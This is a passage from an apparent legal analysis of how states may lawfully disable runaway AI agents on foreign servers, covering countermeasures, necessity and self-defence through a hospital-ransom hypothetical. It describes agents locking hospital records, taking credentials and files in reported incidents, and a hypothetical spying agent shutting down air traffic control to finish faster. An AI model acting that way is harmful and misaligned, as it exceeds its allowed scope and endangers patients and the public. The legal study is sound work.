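This is a minor problem if a government runs the agent itself. That government has a duty to stop its own wrongful conduct, and disabling the agent stops it. Schmitt defines a countermeasure as an act designed to end another state's unlawful operation, and gives hacking back as an example. The Commission's commentary offers some support, since it describes countermeasures as a way "to procure cessation and reparation". "Procure" is broader than "induce", but the article itself uses "induce".

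The problem is more serious with a private company's agent, because the government's duty is to take reasonable steps to stop the agent. If the injured state deletes the agent, it does the government's job without inducing the government to do it. The government still hasn't taken any steps, and the attack no longer gives it a reason to.

Stopping the agent can still count as inducement if the government has something left to do and a reason to do it. Suppose the injured state's officials pause the agent, repeat their demand and promise to leave the server as soon as the local police take over. Most governments would dislike having foreign officials in a server on their territory, and this one could end the intrusion by meeting its duty, so the intrusion puts pressure on it, as the order against Air France did. The argument is stronger if the agent can restart elsewhere, because the injured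 state cannot then stop it permanently on its own. It is weakest if officials delete the agent without making any demand and call the deletion a countermeasure afterwards.

An injured state that disables an agent will usually want to protect its own people as well as press the responsible government to comply. If the measure puts real pressure on that government, the wish to protect people should not make it unlawful, though no court appears to have decided this for a cyber operation. According to the commentary, the word "only" in Article 49 applies to the purpose of a countermeasure, so a strict reader might say that any second motive makes it unlawful. That reading seems too strict, because the commentary warns against punishment as a motive, and the exception for urgent countermeasures exists to let a state preserve its rights.

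A countermeasure does not have to target the agent. Schmitt points out that the injured state may target systems unrelated to the attack or respond outside cyberspace. Suspending a treaty fits the purpose condition better than deleting an agent, because it works only if the other government changes its mind. For the same reason, it is nearly useless when the injured state has only six hours to act. Suspension is more useful afterwards, since a state may also take countermeasures to obtain compensation for a wrong that has ended.

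### Who may act, and against whom

A countermeasure excuses only the breach of an obligation owed to the state that did wrong. If the operator is in one country and the servers are in another, a wrong by the operator's government does not give the injured state a right to enter the servers. Germany sank a Portuguese ship during the First World War, while Portugal was neutral, and defended the sinking as a reprisal against Britain. In the *Cysne* case (1930), the tribunal held that a state may take reprisals only against the state that provoked them.

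The law treats side effects more leniently. In the Commission's example, an injured state suspends a trade agreement and companies lose business or even go bankrupt, but they cannot complain if they had no rights of their own in the matter. The same probably applies to a foreign shop whose website goes down while officials pause an agent. It may not apply if the officials delete a foreign government's records, because the deletion could breach an obligation owed to that state.

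This limit matters for agents because they can work through other people's machines, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. If an injured state disabled a relay in a country whose government knew nothing about it, the state could not justify this as a countermeasure, even if another government was plainly at fault.

Only a state may take countermeasures, and only against another state, as Stroppa explains, so private firms have no right to take them. A hospital's security firm could not justify a break-in on the ground that a foreign government had failed to stop the agent. If the firm acts on its own government's instructions, the break-in becomes the government's act, and the government must meet every condition for countermeasures. A government could also adopt the break-in afterwards, but it would then be responsible for an entry made without a prior demand. The US programme for private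 hackers does not avoid this problem, because written approval from US officials does not show that the country where the computers are located has done anything wrong.

The injured state also bears the risk of blaming the wrong government. According to CCDCOE, the burden of proof is on that state, and tribunals tend to require clear and convincing evidence, which must show that the state's factual claims are substantially more likely than not to be true.

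Investigators might trace an agent to the wrong country. Even if they trace it correctly, they might assume the government there is doing nothing when it is already dealing with the agent but hasn't told anyone. Telephoning that government just before acting would at least reveal whether police were already at the data centre.

### Can an ally act for the injured state?

A state may be entitled to take a countermeasure but lack the specialists to carry it out. States disagree about whether a more capable ally may act in its place. Delerue distinguishes two arguments that governments often confuse. An uninjured state takes a collective countermeasure because the injured state has asked it to. It takes a third-party countermeasure because the wrong breached an obligation owed to all states, such as the ban on aggression, or to a group of states to which it belongs.

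Eleven of the 33 states have taken a position on at least one of these, according to Delerue.

| State and date of latest position | Collective countermeasures | Third-party countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland (2023), Costa Rica (2023) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Estonia (2021) | Permitted | Not addressed |
| New Zealand (2020) | Open to the idea in limited circumstances | Not addressed |
| Poland (2022), Austria (2024), Colombia (2025) | Not addressed | Permitted |
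| Denmark (2023) | Unclear | In favour, but considers the law unsettled |
| Britain (2022) | Unclear | Unclear |
| France (2019, repeated in 2021), Canada (2022) | Not permitted | Not addressed |

A government that fails to stop a runaway agent would ordinarily wrong only the state that suffers the harm. Poland, Austria and Colombia support third-party countermeasures, but for this reason their position would seldom help an ally that wants to disable the agent. Only Estonia, Ireland and Costa Rica accept that an ally may act at the injured state's request, and Ireland accepts this mainly for breaches of the most fundamental rules of international law.

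France and Canada's argument against collective countermeasures is stronger under existing law. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that even if Nicaragua had supported armed groups in neighbouring countries, only those countries, and not the United States, could have taken proportionate countermeasures. Supporters of collective countermeasures can reply that the United States had used force and that its allies had not asked it to act, so the Court did not have to consider a peaceful measure taken on request.

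Some practice supports collective countermeasures, which uninjured states take on behalf of an injured one. After Argentina took control of part of the Falkland Islands in 1982, the members of the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand imposed trade sanctions at Britain's request. The International Law Commission nevertheless called such practice "limited and rather embryonic", and in Article 54 it left open what uninjured states may do. Canada joined the 1982 sanctions but now sees too little practice to consider collective countermeasures lawful in cyberspace.

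The main argument for changing the law to allow collective countermeasures is fairness. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) explain that these countermeasures are attractive because states' technical abilities are so unequal. They describe France and Canada, which object to collective countermeasures, as technologically advanced. Such states lose less than others from a rule that leaves each victim to defend itself. Supporters also compare collective countermeasures with collective self-defence, which the UN Charter allows against an armed attack.

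The main objection is that powerful states could abuse the right. James Crawford, who guided the Commission's final work on the Articles, associated countermeasures, especially collective ones, with a history of "gunboat diplomacy". The risk of abuse is smaller if an ally pauses one agent for a few hours on a written request than if it imposes open-ended sanctions. States that cannot agree on a general right might still accept one limited to such pauses.

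In the meantime, Canada's position allows a practical compromise, because it accepts that an injured state may ask for technical or legal help as long as that state alone decides how to respond. An ally could find a way into the server and test the command to disable the agent, while an official of the injured state decided whether to send it. The ally might also lend its specialists to the injured state under Article 6 of the Articles on State Responsibility, so that their acts would count as the injured state's.

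Governments are still working out their views. ComplexDiscovery reports that Belgium published a position in 2025 and Slovenia published one in 2026. It also reports that Estonia, whose president opened this debate in May 2019, plans to revise its position.

### If Country A refuses to act

In the hospital case, suppose Country A receives Country C's warning in the first hour. In the third hour, Country A confirms that it has read the logs but refuses to act because the company is an important exporter. If due diligence binds Country A and covers this agent, the refusal is a wrongful act. Country C should immediately demand that Country A stop the agent, and it can give notice in the same message that it will act within the hour if Country A does not. Country C can rely on urgency to skip the negotiations.

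Country C still could not enter the 40 servers as a countermeasure against Country A, because the servers are in Country B. It would need a target in Country A. If a developer there serves the model over the internet, Country C could enter the developer's systems and suspend the company's account until Country A's police took over. This would be easy to reverse and would not affect the developer's other customers, though programs already running in the hospitals might continue. But Country C would have to break into a well-defended technology company in about two hours, which few governments could do. If a more capable ally broke in instead, Country A could object that collective countermeasures are unlawful.

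If the agent runs entirely in Country B, Country C may find nothing useful to switch off in Country A. Country C could suspend a treaty with Country A or withhold a payment it owes, but surgery would stop long before either measure had any effect.

### If Country B knew nothing

Suppose instead that Country C's warning to Country B went to an address that nobody monitors. The location of the servers does not prove that Country B has done anything wrong, so Country C cannot take a countermeasure against it, whatever Country A has done. If the warning had reached Country B's official contact point and nobody had opened it, Country C could argue that Country B should have known, although some states may recognise only actual knowledge.

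Country C must give Country B a reasonable chance to act before entering the servers, so calling in the fifth hour and entering ten minutes later would not be enough. Country C should still call, because Country B might consent, and then Country C would not need a countermeasure.

If Country C entered Country B's servers without consent and called it a countermeasure, Country C would be the wrongdoer, unless the intrusion was too slight to breach sovereignty. Country B could demand compensation and, after following the same steps, take countermeasures against Country C. Country C would have to plead necessity to enter the servers of a state that has done nothing wrong, since that plea does not require a wrongful act by anyone.

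## When does the plea of necessity allow a state to disable an agent abroad?

A state that pleads necessity claims that breaching an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Country C could make that claim even against a Country B that had never heard of the agent. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility sets five conditions, and the state must meet all of them:

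1. The act protects an essential interest.
2. That interest is in grave and imminent peril.
3. The act is the only way to protect it.
4. The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it breaches, or of the international community as a whole.
5. The state that acts did not contribute to the situation.

A state also cannot plead necessity if the obligation it breached rules out the plea, as some treaties on armed conflict do. The International Law Commission expected the plea to succeed only rarely and worded the article as a ban with exceptions.

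In theory, necessity fits a runaway agent better than a countermeasure does. A state of necessity can arise from a natural disaster or from a program that nobody controls. The state in danger does not have to identify the operator, prove that a government controlled the agent or show a failure of due diligence. It may act before the harm happens, and it can aim to end the danger without having to induce a foreign government to act.

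*The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) makes the fullest case for using the plea against cyber operations. Arimatsu and Schmitt think the plea is most useful when nobody knows who is behind an attack, when a private group acts alone, or when the attack may not have broken international law. For example, a foreign state might repeatedly interrupt another country's electricity without damaging any equipment. Governments disagree about whether that breaches sovereignty, so a countermeasure would be risky, but the victim could still plead necessity if the interruptions were dangerous enough.

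### Which states accept the plea?

CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* quotes eight states that accept the plea for cyber operations: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. An expert panel advising Japan's government considered the plea easier to use than countermeasures. The Netherlands says that a state need not determine the precise origin of the damage or whether another state is responsible. Germany agrees that a state may act before it has clearly established the origin, but expects the state to keep trying to identify it.

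The closest example to an agent on a rented server comes from Norway's contribution to the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), which describes an attack that uses infrastructure in a third country. Norway says the injured state may, under certain conditions, destroy or disrupt the operation even if this violates the third country's sovereignty. The example assumes that the attack is "internationally wrongful", which an accident caused by a private company's agent might not be. But Norway's general definition of necessity covers any grave and imminent peril, "whether cyber in nature or not", so excluding accidents would be odd.

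Governments have hardly tested the plea in cyber incidents. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, knew of no state practice showing how it works in one. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, found that state practice on the plea was still rare and mostly concerned economic disputes. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older emergencies, including an oil spill and a dispute over dams.

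### The *Torrey Canyon* and the Danube dams

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground on rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. Large amounts of oil spilled and threatened the English coast. After several attempts to contain the spill failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and the operation worked. Britain offered no legal justification, saying only that the danger was extreme and that it had tried every other means first. Neither the owner nor any government protested.

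The International Law Commission cites the incident in support of the plea. It is a rather weak precedent, since Britain never pleaded necessity and other governments may have kept quiet because they approved of the result. The facts still resemble those of a runaway agent. The ship was private property, nobody had meant to pollute the coast, and the damage was getting worse while officials looked for a solution. However, the ship lay on the high seas, whereas a server is normally on some state's territory.

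In the leading judgment on necessity, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea on several grounds. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended its work in 1989 and later abandoned part of the project, arguing that the dams would harm the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The Court did accept that necessity is part of customary law and that Hungary's environmental concerns related to an essential interest.

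The dangers were uncertain, and many lay far in the future. Hungary could also have dealt with them in other ways, for example by discharging gravel into the river to counter erosion below the Nagymaros dam and treating the river water before people drank it. Hungary had also helped to create the situation. It had signed the treaty, asked for the work to slow down and later agreed to speed it up, then stopped a few months later. The Court added that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

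### An essential interest in grave and imminent peril

Whether an interest is essential depends on the circumstances. The Netherlands counts the electricity grid, water supply and banking among its essential interests. Germany considers protecting citizens against serious physical harm essential for every state, whether or not the attack hits critical infrastructure. Germany's position is the most helpful to a country whose hospitals are under attack, because it bases the essential interest on the patients' safety.

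Arimatsu and Schmitt also include healthcare, but they warn that a government cannot settle the question by labelling something "critical infrastructure". A port may be essential to a country that imports its food by sea but not to one that relies on roads. By the same reasoning, a country with 300 hospitals might find it hard to argue that one small clinic's computer system is essential, though this would be much easier if the clinic's patients were likely to die.

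The peril must be grave as well as real. In the *Russian Indemnity* case (1912), the Ottoman Empire blamed its poor finances for paying a debt late. The tribunal replied that borrowing the relatively small sum of six million francs would hardly have endangered the empire. The Netherlands excludes mere inconvenience, though its position could cover a collapse of nearly the whole internet. For Germany, the more important an interest is to the basic functioning of the state, the less grave the peril must be. Neither Germany nor the Czech Republic requires physical damage, and a state may act before it knows the total damage. An agent that locks thousands of files in an emergency ward could therefore pose a grave enough peril, while one that fills a ministry's website with nonsense probably could not.

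Imminence is harder to judge. The Court in the Danube case required much more than a possibility, but held that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. The Tallinn Manual went further and accepted that a state may act when it is about to lose its last opportunity to prevent the harm. Arimatsu and Schmitt support this standard because a state may get only one chance to stop an attack. Schaller doubts that this standard is customary law and warns that it makes early action too easy to defend. A government could nearly always claim that it would have lost its best chance by waiting.

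Suppose investigators discover that an agent has collected passwords for a power grid but has not used them. The agent is harder to predict than malware on a timer or a human intruder, because its next step depends neither on a fixed instruction nor on a person's decision. The best evidence of what it will do would be what it had done with stolen passwords elsewhere. Even if that evidence suggested an attack, the grid company could change its passwords, so entering a foreign server would rarely be the only way to prevent the harm.

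One sentence in the Commission's commentary suggests that the peril must not yet have occurred. Arimatsu and Schmitt reasonably argue that this does not bar a state from acting once an attack is under way. When an agent has locked a hospital's records, for example, some harm has already happened, but the worst may still be to come.

### How strict is "only way"?

Most pleas of necessity fail because the state had an alternative. The Commission's commentary excludes the plea if any other lawful means is available, even a more expensive or less convenient one. In *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999), Guinea had arrested a tanker that was supplying fuel to fishing boats off its coast, and argued that it needed to protect its tax revenue. The tribunal held that, however essential the revenue was, Guinea could have protected it without extending its customs law to that part of the sea. In a 2007 case about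 Argentina's financial crisis, another tribunal observed that there are always many ways to handle such a crisis. Lahmann concludes that courts have read this condition so strictly that states can hardly ever meet it.

The international lawyers Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel have criticised this case law. As Lahmann explains, they object that a complex crisis needs several measures at once, so no single measure can ever be the only way to deal with it. They also think hindsight influences judges too much. Lahmann expects the first problem to matter less in cyberspace, because an attack usually has one identifiable source and there are few ways to stop it.

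If an agent has copied itself to machines in six countries, deleting any one copy would not end the danger, as it would if the agent ran on a single server. Each of the six governments could then say that entering its territory had achieved nothing by itself. For the plea to make sense, a court would have to judge the operation as a whole.

Hindsight is a problem in both situations. Lahmann proposes that states prepare emergency plans that move from mild steps to intrusive ones. Officials would first disconnect affected systems, repair the flaw and restore backups. They would then normally notify the state where the attack comes from, unless strong signs suggested that this would be useless or make things worse. Only then would they enter a foreign system. A state that had openly followed such a plan would get the benefit of the doubt, even if experts later found a less intrusive solution.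 This is fair because a government with a written plan and a record of its phone calls can show a court what it knew at the time.

The condition also limits how a state may act once it has no lawful alternative. Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that it must choose the method that does least harm to other states from those about equally likely to work. The state does not need to be certain of success, but a slim chance is not enough. Their test is what a reasonable state would have done in the same position.

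A state may also have to accept help. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a state cannot plead necessity if another country offers a lawful solution, such as a tool for unlocking encrypted files. A minority would have considered only the victim state's own capabilities. The majority view follows the commentary, which counts cooperation with other states among the possible alternatives. It also better protects the country whose servers would be affected.

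France mentions distress, a related plea with a slightly easier test. Under Article 24, an official may breach an obligation if there is "no other reasonable way" to save the official's own life or the lives of people in the official's care. The usual example is a pilot who makes an emergency landing without permission. A doctor in a public hospital has patients in their care, but the official who enters the foreign server generally has no one in theirs. The Commission leaves wider emergencies to the plea of necessity.

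### Harm to the other state

Arimatsu and Schmitt treat other states' essential interests as an absolute limit. If disabling an agent would seriously impair such an interest, the plea fails, even if the acting state faces much greater harm. In cases of doubt, they would assume the impairment is serious. The Commission's commentary sounds more like a balancing test, in which the interest at risk must, on a reasonable assessment, outweigh all other considerations.

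Schaller questions whether customary law contains this condition at all. In the older cases, governments hardly compared their interests, and the Tallinn Manual puts the condition in its commentary instead of the rule itself. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Robert Sloane, Schaller traces the idea to national criminal law. Schaller worries that this uncertainty will let states act without considering the damage they cause abroad. But the doubt matters less for cyber operations than it did in 2017, because the positions of France, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic all include some form of the condition.

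To defeat the plea, the territorial state would have to point to harm beyond the entry itself, such as a long occupation of its networks or the loss of a service its people depend on. A government might argue that any entry seriously impairs an essential interest, its control over its own territory, and Schaller lists territorial integrity among the interests that could be essential. But if that were enough, no state could ever plead necessity for entering a foreign server, and Norway's example would be impossible.

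This makes it important to know what else runs on the machine. Pausing one customer's programs will seldom affect an essential interest, but switching off a whole server might if a hospital or a payment system uses it. Officials acting from abroad may have no list of the server's users.

### Poor security as contribution

A state's contribution to the emergency defeats the plea only if it is, in the commentary's words, "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". A government whose own ministry had deployed the agent would clearly have made such a contribution. The more common question will be whether a state contributes by neglecting its cyber security.

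The Tallinn Manual says that merely failing to protect a network does not bar a state from pleading necessity. Lahmann finds no clear reasoning behind this and disagrees. By 2004 the UN General Assembly was urging states to protect critical information systems, and governments have since repeated that basic security is part of responsible behaviour. Lahmann would therefore deny the plea to a state whose complete neglect caused the emergency. Because poorer states should not have to meet the same standard as rich ones, Lahmann favours requiring some fault as well as a causal link before the plea is barred.

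The North Korean ransomware WannaCry disrupted medical care in Britain in 2017, and Lahmann cites it as an example of what happens when organisations neglect simple precautions such as software updates. If a government had ignored years of warnings about its hospitals, it would seem unfair to let it break into an innocent country's servers to fix the problem, but denying the plea would punish patients for the government's mistake. Lahmann's standard of complete neglect seems about right, because a state would not lose the plea over ordinary carelessness or flaws that nobody knew about before the agent found them.

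### Does necessity justify the act or merely excuse it?

Lawyers disagree about whether necessity justifies an act, which makes it lawful, or only excuses it, which leaves it unlawful but frees whoever did it from responsibility. The answer affects whether an ally may help.

Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state to commit an internationally wrongful act. The commentary limits this to cases where the helper intends to make the wrongful act easier and where the act would also have been wrongful if the helper had done it. So an ally may supply the software for Country C's entry if necessity makes that entry lawful, because there is then no wrongful act to assist. But if necessity only excuses Country C, the ally may be helping with a wrongful act and have no excuse of its own.

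The German scholar Helmut Aust, whose argument Lahmann discusses, supports the narrower view. Self-defence and countermeasures respond to another state's conduct and help restore respect for the law, whereas necessity responds to an outside danger, and the state that suffers the intrusion may be blameless. Aust sees no good reason to extend necessity to helpers. Several governments wanted the Commission to make a similar distinction.

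The Commission refused, and listed necessity with self-defence and countermeasures as a circumstance "precluding wrongfulness". Lahmann thinks this wording is difficult to ignore, though there are convincing arguments on both sides. States have not been clear either. The Czech position on the Cyber Policy Portal describes a state that meets the conditions as acting "in conformity with international law", which sounds like a justification. Sweden refers to an excuse, and Norway says that the state does not "incur responsibility".

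Arimatsu and Schmitt see good policy reasons for allowing other states to help, as long as the victim asks for the help and sets its limits. Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 sought help from more capable countries during cyberattacks. If the law forbade such help, a desperate government might call the incident an armed attack so that allies could join in its defence. But help also brings powerful states into the dispute, which could make it worse.

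Whichever view is right, helping the victim differs from acting in its place. Lahmann would reserve the plea for the state in danger, so an ally that sent the command itself would need a separate justification. The two are hard to distinguish when the ally writes the software and finds the way in, and the victim only sends the command. Article 16 requires knowledge, so Lahmann also considers whether the victim could protect its ally by telling it as little as possible. That would not work if the ally deliberately avoided learning the facts, and an ally that knows too little may also disable the wrong machine. It is safer for the ally to lend specialists to the victim, so that their acts count as the victim's own.

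Whether the entry was lawful or only excused may also matter to the country where the server is located, because countermeasures are allowed only in response to a wrongful act. If the entry was only excused, that country could at least argue that there was one. In either case, Article 27 leaves open whether it should receive compensation.

### The fear of abuse

In 1914 Germany pleaded necessity for invading Belgium and Luxembourg, and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. The episode explains why many governments distrust the plea, though whether it could excuse any use of force today is a separate dispute. Even Britain, which had bombed the *Torrey Canyon* three decades earlier, warned during the drafting of the Articles that necessity would be open to very serious abuse.

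Schaller thinks the plea is more likely to be abused in cyberspace. Attacks develop quickly and their source is hard to identify, so a government that wants to enter a rival's networks could easily find an emergency to cite. The rival might also mistake a genuine emergency measure for an attack and retaliate. AI agents could increase the danger of abuse, because a state could blame a runaway agent for an intrusion that its own officials had planned.

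Defenders of the plea can point to its strict conditions and to case law in which courts enforce them severely, but few cyber operations reach a court. In practice, the state in danger decides within hours, on evidence that others cannot see. A state that intends to rely on necessity should therefore promptly tell the other government what it did and why. If it hides the operation, others will find it hard to believe later that it acted to save patients' lives.

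Schaller's solution is to agree on procedures before the next emergency, as governments did after the *Torrey Canyon*. The Intervention Convention of 1969, a treaty on oil spills at sea, replaced a doubtful plea with an express power. A coastal state may act on the high seas if a shipping accident creates a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution to its coast and is likely to have major harmful consequences. The treaty attaches these conditions:

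- **Consultation:** The coastal state must first consult other affected states, especially the one where the ship is registered. It must also notify people whose interests its measures are likely to affect and consider their views. It may skip these steps in cases of extreme urgency.
- **Proportionality:** Its measures must be proportionate and go no further than reasonably necessary. It has to consider how likely the pollution is, whether the measures will work and what damage they may do.
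- **Reporting:** It must report what it has done to the states and people concerned and to the international shipping organisation.
- **Compensation and disputes:** It must pay for damage caused by measures that went further than reasonably necessary. Disputes that the parties cannot settle go to conciliation and then arbitration.

A similar treaty for AI agents could name the contact points that a state must call and set how long it must wait for an answer. It could also limit the state to pausing an agent. Governments would find it harder to accept than the oil treaty, because it would give foreign officials access to machines on their territory. Schaller suggests starting with a political code of conduct, which could develop into customary law if states came to regard it as binding. Rules about notice would be a good start, since a government loses little by promising to give notice before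 it enters a foreign server.

### Country C enters the servers

Suppose the 12 hospitals in Country C have reached the fifth hour, and their backups are locked too. Ambulances have moved the patients who can travel, but 30 who need surgery that night are too ill to move. The agent runs on downloaded weights, so no developer can cut it off, and neither the company nor the host is answering. Country B's duty officer has read the logs and sent police to the data centre, but they will not arrive before morning, and nobody with authority to consent can be found.

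Country B has made a reasonable effort, so Country C cannot take a countermeasure against it. Country C's cyber security agency has obtained a working password for the servers from the hospitals' logs. It has also found evidence that the key to the records is on one of the 40 machines.

The patients' safety is an essential interest under Germany's test, and the danger to them is grave and less than an hour away. Country C has tried the host, the company, both governments and its own backups, so entering one server to copy the key would probably meet the "only way" condition. Doing so would not stop anyone's programs, so it could hardly impair an essential interest of Country B. If the hospitals kept their systems reasonably secure, Country C also did not contribute to the emergency.

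Country C needs a separate argument for pausing the agent. If the hospitals can disconnect from the internet and unlock their records offline, Country C does not have to pause the agent, and the plea covers only copying the key. But if doctors can reach the records only through an online system, the hospitals have to stay connected, and the agent could lock the files again as soon as someone opened them. Country C could first ask its network companies to block the 40 servers. If the agent got around the block through relays, pausing it might be the only way left to keep the records available.

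Country C should pause only the agent's programs, without affecting the other 3,000 customers. Deleting the agent would go further than the emergency requires, because a pause is enough to protect the patients. Once the records are safe, Country C's duty to respect Country B's sovereignty applies again in full, so Country C's officials should hand over to the local police and leave the servers. On these facts the plea would probably succeed, although no court has ruled on a similar case.

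Changing a single fact can defeat it:

| Changed fact | Effect on the plea |
|---|---|
| The hospitals can operate safely from paper records if they postpone routine surgery | It fails, because the delay is inconvenient but the peril is no longer grave |
| The host answers and offers to suspend the company's account for a large fee | It fails, because a lawful alternative exists and its cost does not matter |
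| Country B's police will reach the data centre in time to save the key and stop the agent | It fails, because Country C can wait for them |
| A third country offers a tool that will unlock the records in time | It fails on the majority view of the Tallinn experts, though a minority would disagree |
| Country C can stop the agent only by switching off all 40 servers, which also run Country B's ambulance service | It fails, because Country C would seriously impair an essential interest of Country B |
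| Country C's own health ministry set the agent to work | It fails, because Country C contributed to the emergency |
| The health ministry ignored years of warnings about the hospitals' security | Disputed: it may survive under the Tallinn Manual but would probably fail on Lahmann's view |

Delay can also defeat the plea. If Country C had the logs in the first hour but called no one until the fifth, Country B could argue that its police would have arrived in time if Country C had called earlier. Country C might reply that by the fifth hour it had no alternative. That reply is weak because accepting it would reward a government for wasting time, and a court could treat the delay as a substantial contribution to the emergency.

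If the 40 servers turned out to be only relays and the key was elsewhere, entering them would not help the patients. Country C might still be excused if its evidence had been good, since it has to judge by what it could reasonably know at the time. But it would have to stop as soon as it discovered the mistake.

### Why the plea would fail for the Medicare breach

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 would not have come close to meeting these conditions, even if Australian officials had noticed OpenAI's agent while it was copying files and had wanted to enter the company's machines in the United States to stop it. Medicare may be an essential interest, but the minor harm to its statistics portal fell well short of a grave peril.

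Australia also had simple alternatives. It could have telephoned OpenAI, which controlled the agent, or taken the portal offline without touching anyone else's machines. By the time the government learned of the breach in September, the agent was long gone and no peril remained.

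## Could a state use force against an agent or the machines that run it?

A missile strike on a foreign data centre would stop an agent running there, but the law on force is much stricter than the law on entering servers. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. A state may use force on another's territory only with that state's consent, with UN Security Council authorisation or in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

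Most ways of disabling an agent do not involve force. Schmitt and Pakkam's *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (2024) found that every state that has addressed the question judges a cyber operation by its consequences. An operation that causes substantial injury or physical damage is force. States disagree about operations that only stop computers working or delete data. New Zealand, Costa Rica and the EU accept that these can count if their effects are comparable to a conventional attack's. Norway would include sabotage that destabilises a country's banks. Buchan, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026), thinks purely economic harm should not count, because the ban on force is about violence.

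Buchan also concludes from state practice that placing software in a foreign network, however large the intrusion, is not a use of force until the software does harm. Pausing an agent on a foreign server would therefore breach sovereignty at most. Wiping every machine in a data centre might be a use of force even if the building was undamaged.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, identified by their "scale and effects". According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self defence*, a cyber operation clearly qualifies only if it kills or seriously injures a number of people or significantly damages property. The United States is an outlier in claiming a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force.

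No known agent incident comes close to either threshold. The agents at Hugging Face took some internal datasets and credentials, and the agent in the Medicare portal read files and left a small test file. Politis' *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* describes the Hugging Face incident as a large-scale attack, but the legal test is based on deaths and damage, not the number of commands an agent sends.

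The hospital case is closer, because patients could die when surgery stops. Ransomware at a hospital is the usual example of indirect harm. The Tallinn Manual counts all the reasonably foreseeable effects of an operation toward whether it is an armed attack, so those deaths would probably count, though lawyers could still disagree about how many deaths make an armed attack.

### Can there be an armed attack that nobody intended?

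Suppose a government sends its own agent to spy on a foreign network by copying files, with no intent to hurt anyone. The agent shuts the network down to finish sooner. Air traffic control fails as a result, and two aircraft crash.

Most scholars who have considered the point think a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intended to use force against the affected state. On that view the crashes, though disastrous, are not a use of force. Buchan disagrees and would hold the government responsible for effects it caused and should reasonably have expected.

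Both sides cite the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by US aircraft using outdated maps. Supporters of the intention requirement point out that China did not accuse the United States of breaching Article 2(4). Buchan replies that China called the bombing unlawful "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. Since none of them named Article 2(4), the incident is weak evidence for either side. Recent statements on cyber operations support Buchan more strongly. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and Buchan finds no national position that makes intention a condition. But a government that leaves intention out of a short position paper has not necessarily rejected the requirement, and the United States lists intent among the factors it considers.

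Buchan's approach uses causation to limit state responsibility. A state is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state in its position could have foreseen. If a surveillance drone crashes in a storm that forecasters predicted, the state that launched it is responsible for the damage, but not if the storm was a freak event. With AI, foreseeability depends largely on testing. If a state deploys a system without adequate testing, almost any harm is foreseeable, so the state is responsible for nearly all the results.

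Buchan's test can be stricter than a rule against carelessness. If a state hides a virus in a sealed network and a technician accidentally lets it out, the state is responsible for the damage elsewhere even if it took reasonable precautions, because viruses are known to escape. Buchan doubted that current systems could develop an ability to attack that their developers had not given them, but the incidents of 2026 make that doubt harder to sustain.

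Buchan writes about the ban on force. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) goes further and argues that an accident can be an armed attack, because the Court looks at scale and effects rather than intentions. The Court's judgments are less clear. In *Nicaragua* it found some border incursions hard to classify, partly because it knew little about their possible motivations. In *Oil Platforms* (2003) it considered whether a mine had been laid with the specific intention of harming US ships. It is therefore arguable, but far from settled, that an accident can be an armed attack.

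An accident also makes force harder to defend in practice. Self-defence must be necessary, and force may not be if the government whose agent has gone wrong would switch it off once told, as many would. But the victim may not know that it is dealing with an accident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, a US research organisation, in which players acted as the president's security advisers during a massive cyberattack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and they learned that uncontrolled agents were responsible only in the second round. A real government that struck before it had finished tracing the attack could start a war over a malfunction.

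### Private agents and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Article 2(4) binds states, so a private company's agent cannot breach it. Whether such an agent can commit an armed attack is disputed. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack "by one State against another State". Supporters of a wider right cite Security Council Resolution 1368, which recognised the right of self-defence the day after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. A government submission to the UN, available on the Cyber Policy Portal, says the right applies against cyber attackers whether or not they are states. Tsagourias, in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, notes that the debate is old but that private groups' attacks have become more frequent and sophisticated.

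Even if a private attack counts as an armed attack, the attacker is on some state's territory. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, the victim state may use force there without consent if the territorial state will not or cannot stop the attack. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* sets out states' positions on the doctrine, drawing on a survey by Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks.

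| Position on the doctrine | States |
|---|---|
| Have invoked it explicitly | Australia, Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Russia (in 2002), Turkey, the United States |
| Have relied on similar reasoning | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
| Ambiguous | Denmark, Egypt, France, India, Norway, Portugal and others |
| Reject it | Cuba, Ecuador, Syria, Venezuela |

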